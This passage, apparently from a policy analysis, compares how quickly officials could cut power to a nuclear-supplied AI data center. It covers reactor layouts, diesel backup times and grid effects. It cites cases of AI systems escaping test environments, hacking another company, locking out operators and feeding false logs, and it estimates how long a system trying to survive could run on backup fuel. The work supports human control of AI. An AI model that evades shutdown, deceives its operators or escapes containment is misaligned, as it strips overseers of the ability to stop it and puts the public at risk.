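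Aalo will need NRC licensing to sell its reactors widely. It plans to install them at Crusoe's commercial sites by the end of 2029. Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that commercial civilian reactors need an NRC license even if the Energy Department or the Army has authorized the design. Under the proposed rule, the NRC would give credit for that earlier authorization. This would save time, but it could make the NRC more reluctant to reopen questions another agency had settled.

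The NRC has been moving faster on new designs. In November 2026 it issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, according to the agency's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). A company with a construction permit can build a reactor but needs further permission to run it.

### Could small reactors supply a campus without the grid?

PJM's curtailment rules would not apply to a campus with no grid connection. Today's large reactors need the grid, but if small ones could run without it, only the reactor's regulator and the companies on the site would have direct control over the power.

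Aalo's commercial product, the Pod, would combine five 10-megawatt reactors with one shared turbine. The company markets the Pod as able to run alongside the grid or independently of it, but has not yet demonstrated either. Loszak said the company was interested in using Aalo-X to test islanded operation, startup, refuelling, equipment failures and changing computer demand.

Changing demand is probably the easiest of these problems. The chips in a large AI training run often start and pause together, so a campus's demand can change by many megawatts within seconds, and without a grid something on site must absorb the difference. Suppose demand on a 50-megawatt Pod drops suddenly by 15 megawatts, and the reactors can reduce their output by 5 percent of full power a minute, a typical figure for modern reactors designed to follow demand. They would need six minutes to catch up. The surplus would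 start at 15 megawatts and shrink steadily to zero, so a battery would have to absorb

½ × 15 MW × 0.1 hours = 0.75 megawatt-hours

That is a modest battery for a site this size, though it would also need to respond fast enough to keep voltage and frequency stable. Loszak mentioned batteries and power electronics, and said the reactor should operate in whatever way best suits its safety and economics. This suggests that Aalo expects that equipment to handle most of the fluctuations.

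Refuelling is harder because of the shared turbine. If Aalo can refuel one reactor while the other four run, a Pod would still produce about 40 megawatts. But if the turbine failed or needed major maintenance, the campus would lose all 50 megawatts. A campus with one Pod would need a second as a spare, which would roughly double the cost of its power plant. A 500-megawatt campus with ten Pods could cover the loss of one turbine with an eleventh Pod, so independence from the grid makes more economic sense for a large campus.

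A safety order against one reactor would reduce a Pod's output by only a fifth. But Aalo intends to build identical reactors in a factory, so a design defect could affect all of them. In 1979 the NRC shut five reactors because they shared a faulty computer program. A similar order could cut off the entire supply of an off-grid campus powered by 50 copies of the same reactor.

To start without outside power, a plant needs another source of electricity for its pumps, controls and instruments. A sodium-cooled plant also has to keep its coolant above 98°C, or the sodium solidifies in the pipes. For a small plant, batteries or a diesel generator could probably run the equipment and keep the sodium hot. Aalo's site in Idaho has a line from the laboratory's substation, so running the first reactor there will not show that a Pod can start without outside power unless Aalo disconnects the line for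 a test.

Cooling a stopped reactor without the grid looks more achievable. The Energy Department's EBR-II, a sodium-cooled research reactor, ran for 30 years next to what is now Aalo's site. In 1986, with the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled, operators cut electricity to the main coolant pumps. The reactor's power fell on its own, and the fuel was undamaged. Aalo would still have to show that its own design would respond as safely.

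The Navy has run reactors without a grid since the 1950s, so the basic idea works. A submarine's reactor adjusts to changing demand for months at sea, and the crew can restart it using batteries or a diesel generator. But the Navy uses highly enriched fuel that civilian plants cannot get, employs a large trained crew for each reactor, and does not have to compete with gas turbines on price.

Crusoe also expects to buy power from Blue Energy for a separate project at the Port of Victoria in Texas. Blue Energy, a developer, would start with gas generation and add small reactors later. If the gas plant stayed in service after that, shutting down the reactors might not shut down the computers, even on a campus without a grid connection.

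## One stop order applied to each kind of site

Suppose federal officials decide that an AI system must stop, but the company running it refuses or has lost control of it. The system is on a 960-megawatt campus, the largest size Amazon planned at Susquehanna. The officials order the campus's electricity cut off, and the shutdown time is measured from when the order reaches whoever controls the right switch. Obtaining a valid order could take much longer than carrying it out, because Congress has not written a law for this purpose.

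### Who has proposed cutting the power

Several researchers treat a power cut as a possible last resort. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as "relatively technically straightforward" if the AI is confined to data centers. For a system that has spread further, it suggests research into partial grid shutdowns, electromagnetic pulse weapons and cyberweapons, but concedes that this may not be feasible.

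*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that operators unplug a data center from both its primary and backup power supplies. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by measuring how much power the site draws and checking how much its own generators can produce. Unplugging a whole building also stops any important ordinary computing inside it, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips apart from other machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists power generation and distribution among the things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide, which makes them targets for anyone trying to contain it.

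The most detailed criticism comes from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026). They rank six responses to an out-of-control AI and put disconnection from the grid last, as the least precise and most costly. The five before it are monitoring the system, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, having the operator shut down the data center, and forcing internet companies to disconnect the data center. They call a grid cutoff "at best a weak backstop", partly because backup power would keep the data center running.

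Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut power when a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware they can identify. In a larger emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If the system could copy itself to other computers faster than officials could issue orders, cutting one site's power would probably achieve little. Vermeer, writing for RAND, a policy research organization, examined measures with worldwide reach that the United States could take alone. Each had significant limitations and risks, and the paper did not cover local measures such as cutting power to a single campus.

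None of these researchers appears to consider whether a nuclear supply makes a difference, so a comparison of the four layouts must be inferred from evidence about power plants, data centers and the grid.

### Batteries, diesel and gas

Backup generation affects the timeline more than the reactor does. Batteries come first and only need to last until the generators start. Introl's *UPS and Battery Systems*, a vendor's guide, gives battery times of one to two minutes at the largest companies' data centers and about five minutes at shared ones. Generators typically take over within 10 to 20 seconds. jasonagee's *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* gives a similar minimum of roughly one minute, and up to 30 minutes at some older sites.

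Most operators then rely on diesel, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* reports that large generators burn about 73 gallons an hour for each megawatt and that most sites store enough fuel for about 48 hours. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators and has an interest in making diesel look impractical, but these figures are plausible. There is no agreed standard for how much fuel to store. e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* quotes an analyst who said that some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours because of changing rules in Texas.

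At 73 gallons per megawatt-hour, a 960-megawatt campus would burn about 70,000 gallons of diesel an hour and need 3.4 million gallons to last 48 hours. The actual campus beside Susquehanna may have less. In *CAC Testimony*, Eachus (2025), a nearby resident, counted 204 diesel tanks holding 1.3 million gallons. *DEP Approves Air Quality Permit For Installation Of 53 Emergency Power Generators* (PA Environment Daily, 2026) reports that the state approved 48 large diesel generators and five small ones there in January 2026, about 135 megawatts in all. The campus may have other generators under separate permits, since 204 tanks would be a lot for 53 generators.

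The fuel lasts much longer if the company, or the AI system itself, turns off most of the servers. The table assumes the site can move fuel between tanks or computing work between buildings.

| Computing and cooling kept running | 3.4 million gallons | 1.3 million gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 960 MW | 48 hours | 19 hours |
| 300 MW | 6.4 days | 2.5 days |
| 96 MW | 20 days | 7.7 days |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for a system trying to survive. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. If the dangerous system needed only a tenth of the campus, fuel that would run the whole campus for two days could last nearly three weeks.

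Deliveries could extend all of these times, but they would be easy to interrupt. At full load, the campus would need about 210 tanker trucks a day, each carrying 8,000 gallons, and police could stop them on the road.

Sites that run on gas are harder to shut down because a pipeline keeps delivering fuel. Amazon has proposed 280 natural gas engines as backup at another data center, according to Pennsylvania DEP's *Air Quality Proposed Plan Approval*. Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines supply power for the company's expansion at its Colossus campus. To stop sites like these, officials would also need someone to shut off the gas.

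The timelines below assume one to two minutes of batteries, enough diesel generators for the whole campus, 48 hours of fuel and no deliveries.

### Wired to the plant, with no grid supply

The plant's owner can act first, by opening the breaker on the campus's line. It would want to warn PJM and its own reactor operators, but the job should take minutes. The reactors keep running, and the 960 megawatts goes to the grid.

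On the campus, the batteries take over at once and the generators start within about 20 seconds. The servers lose power a minute or two after the breaker opens if the generators fail, but otherwise run normally until hour 48.

Stopping the reactors takes longer. Both have to stop, because either one could supply the whole campus. If the NRC allowed as much time as it did in 1987 or 1979, the owner could keep a reactor running until hour 36 or hour 48. The diesel would then power the campus until hour 84 or hour 96.

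The company would have up to four days to move the system somewhere else. Officials could order an immediate reactor trip, but that would remove only the first part of the delay, because the campus would still have 48 hours of diesel. The protective equipment would also have to keep the campus from drawing grid power through the plant, which it failed to do at Susquehanna in 2023.

### Wired to the plant, with grid supply

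Officials have to cut both supplies, and the sequence matters because if the plant's owner disconnects its line first, a campus with full network service can switch to the grid and suddenly draw 960 megawatts. If the utility cuts the grid connection first, the campus stays on the reactors and other customers notice little. The plant's owner can then disconnect its line without adding to the load on the grid.

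Cutting both supplies might take an hour or less if both companies are ready. The campus's limited time on diesel power begins only after the second cut. If both supplies reach the campus through the same equipment on the site, opening a single breaker at the campus's edge might cut them both, but someone would have to get to it.

An order that binds only one of the companies could leave the campus running indefinitely. A campus with firm grid service for part of its demand could lose the reactors and still run some of its servers on grid power without diesel, except in a severe shortage.

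Shutting down both reactors but leaving the grid connection in place would be the worst choice, because the campus could keep computing at full power while the grid's other customers bore the loss of the reactors' output.

### On the grid, with a nuclear contract

The contract does not change this timeline. The local utility opens the breakers that feed the campus, probably after coordinating with PJM, and batteries and generators take over as before. The first servers could lose power within a minute or two if the generators fail, or at hour 48 if they work.

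The federal government tested part of the chain of command in January 2026, when the Energy Department gave same-day approval to PJM's request to use data centers' backup generators. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM would have contacted the transmission owners, which would have worked with the companies that supply retail customers, and those companies would have contacted the data centers. The transmission owners wanted messages to go through each customer's usual account representative.

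That procedure was for a severe shortage, and its last step depended on the data center's cooperation. A utility can cut power without that cooperation by opening its own breakers. These are often at a substation the utility controls, so its staff may not have to enter the campus.

Large data centers are built to survive this kind of cutoff. On July 22, 2026, a power line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centers to switch briefly to backup generators, and demand on PJM's grid fell by more than 3,000 megawatts within seconds, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). PJM put the drop at 3,800 megawatts and called it the largest such drop in its history, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers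 running after they lost their grid connection.

Cutting off a 960-megawatt campus would cause a drop in demand about a quarter as large as the one in July. But PJM is considering standards that would require data centers to stay connected through brief faults, so it clearly regards sudden drops as a problem. With even a few minutes' notice, its operators could start reducing output at other plants.

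### Off the grid, with its own reactors

No campus of this size runs this way yet, so the timeline is speculative. A campus using Aalo's planned 50-megawatt Pods would need at least 20 of them, or 100 small reactors, not counting spares.

Without a grid connection, there is no utility or grid operator to carry out the order, so the reactor operator has to do it. It can trip the reactors within seconds or disconnect the lines to the data center. Either has much the same effect, because the reactors have nowhere else to send their power and would have to reduce output sharply or shut down once the lines were disconnected. The servers could lose power within minutes if the backup failed, or at hour 48 if it worked.

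A campus without a grid connection might have more backup power than other campuses, since the company would probably need spare reactors or gas turbines anyway. Officials would have to find and stop all of them.

Every switch would also be on the site, so someone there would have to carry out the order, whether it came from the NRC or the Energy Secretary. If the AI company owned the reactor operator, or was its only customer, officials might be asking for help from the same people who had already refused.

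### What other electricity users lose

With a 960-megawatt campus wired directly to Susquehanna, the two reactors would have 1,560 megawatts left for everyone else, ignoring the plant's own use. Shutting both reactors removes that power:

2,520 MW − 960 MW = 1,560 MW

World Nuclear News gives the plant's output as 2,475 megawatts, which would reduce the loss to 1,515.

If the plant's owner opens only the campus's line, other users lose nothing and another 960 megawatts becomes available to them. Shutting the reactors would instead leave those users short 1,560 megawatts, a difference of 2,520 megawatts between the two methods. Both methods leave the campus on the same diesel generators, so the AI system would keep running for the first two days either way.

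If the campus has full grid service, a shutdown takes more power from other users and none from the campus. When the reactors stop and the campus moves its entire demand to the grid, other users lose the 1,560 megawatts they were getting from the plant and another 960 that the campus now takes, for a total of 2,520 megawatts. Other users would lose the same amount if officials shut Susquehanna to stop a campus that had only signed a contract for its power. Only an off-grid campus's reactors could stop without taking power from anyone else.

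On most days PJM could replace 1,560 megawatts. According to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), PJM forecast a peak of 162,860 megawatts for July 2, 2026, so the loss would have been about 1 percent of demand. But supply was so tight during that day's evening peak that PJM came close to directing data centers and other large users onto their backup generators. The order also cites an assessment that PJM's reserve margin could shrink to 3.8 percent in extreme conditions. At a demand of 160,000 megawatts, that margin is about 6,100 megawatts, and losing the reactors' contribution would use up a quarter of it.

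A long shutdown would be expensive even without blackouts. Replacing 1,560 megawatts for a day takes about 37,000 megawatt-hours. If the replacement cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than the reactors' power, other users would pay almost $1.9 million extra each day. Reactors that the NRC has ordered shut have often stayed shut for months.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown works when people recognize the danger in time, can reach the machines, and do not create a greater hazard by interrupting them. Disconnecting the campus's power line meets the last condition much better than shutting down two large reactors during a heat wave.

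A power shortage would make disconnecting the campus more attractive. Joseph Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, has argued that a plant's power should always go to the grid first in an emergency, according to GP Radar's *Amazon’s Nuclear-Powered Data Center Project Encounters Regulatory Speed Bump*. An owner who agreed with him might do so willingly. Officials would also have their best argument under section 202(c). But the campus could keep computing on diesel, and the shortage might end before its fuel ran out.

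### Ordering the company instead

When a company is able and willing to obey, ordering it to turn its system off is clearly better than cutting off its power. On June 12, 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic disputed the order's justification but complied. Because it could not separate users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to act.

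Ninety minutes is much shorter than the 48 hours a campus could last on diesel. Withdrawing a model also removes it from every data center that serves it, while a power cut affects only one site. The case is imperfect evidence of what would happen in an emergency, because Anthropic controlled its models and chose to comply. It also concerned public access, and the company did not have to switch off every copy.

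In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked another company, as DW reports in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article critical of the bill, describes the bill as an attempt to make companies build the switch into their systems. The article opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A built-in switch might not work against that system, but cutting its power eventually would.

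Colgan and colleagues give a more modest example of a company that cannot comply. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The AI breaks into hundreds of organizations while feeding the firm false logs. An order to the model's original developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no control over the adapted version. The firm itself might not realize it had a problem.

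There is some evidence that inability to stop the system is a common problem with AI agents, which act on their own rather than just answering questions. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational and economic harms mostly lacked the legal or institutional means. Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance documents and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. He proposes emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, which would include power cuts.

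Officials would also need to know which campus to cut off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". In the July hacking incident, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing the source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. If a campus had lost its normal supply at the start of those four days, it would have run out of diesel halfway through. But for most of that time, nobody outside OpenAI could have identified which campus to cut off.

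If officials know the site and the AI company will not act, the data center's operator may be more useful than the utility or the NRC, because it can shut down the servers and keep the generators from starting. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. A court order to the operator could also cover the backup generators, which would otherwise keep the servers running after a grid cutoff.

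Officials could do both, having the line opened immediately and seeking a court order over the next two days while police stopped fuel deliveries. If the judge ruled within a day, the operator could stop the computing well before the tanks ran dry. If the operator also refused, the fuel would still run out, although a system using only a small part of the campus could run for weeks.

The table compares the four layouts, assuming the backup generators work at full load. The number of parties includes only those who must physically cut the normal supply, not the officials who give the order, PJM as coordinator, or anyone needed to disable the generators.

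| Layout | Speed | Legal ground | Parties needed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired to the plant, no grid supply | Line opens in minutes and servers stop at hour 48; with NRC deadlines like those of 1979 and 1987, hour 84 to 96 | No clear power to open the line over the AI alone; NRC orders need a hazard at the plant | One: the plant's owner | Opening the line frees 960 MW; stopping both reactors costs other users 1,560 MW |
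| Wired to the plant, with grid supply | 48 hours after the second supply is cut | As above for the plant's line; grid curtailment rules cover electrical problems and shortages | Two: the plant's owner and the utility | Cutting both supplies frees 960 MW; stopping only the reactors can cost other users 2,520 MW and leave the campus running |
| On the grid, with a nuclear contract | Breakers open in minutes and servers stop at hour 48 | Curtailment rules and section 202(c) cover shortages, not dangerous AI | One: the utility | Cutting the campus off frees 960 MW; stopping the contracted reactors takes their full output from the grid and leaves the campus running |
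| Off the grid, with its own reactors | Reactors trip in seconds and servers stop at hour 48 | NRC orders need a hazard at the plant; the Secretary may have wider contract powers on Energy Department land | One: the reactor operator, who may depend on the AI company | No loss of power for other users |
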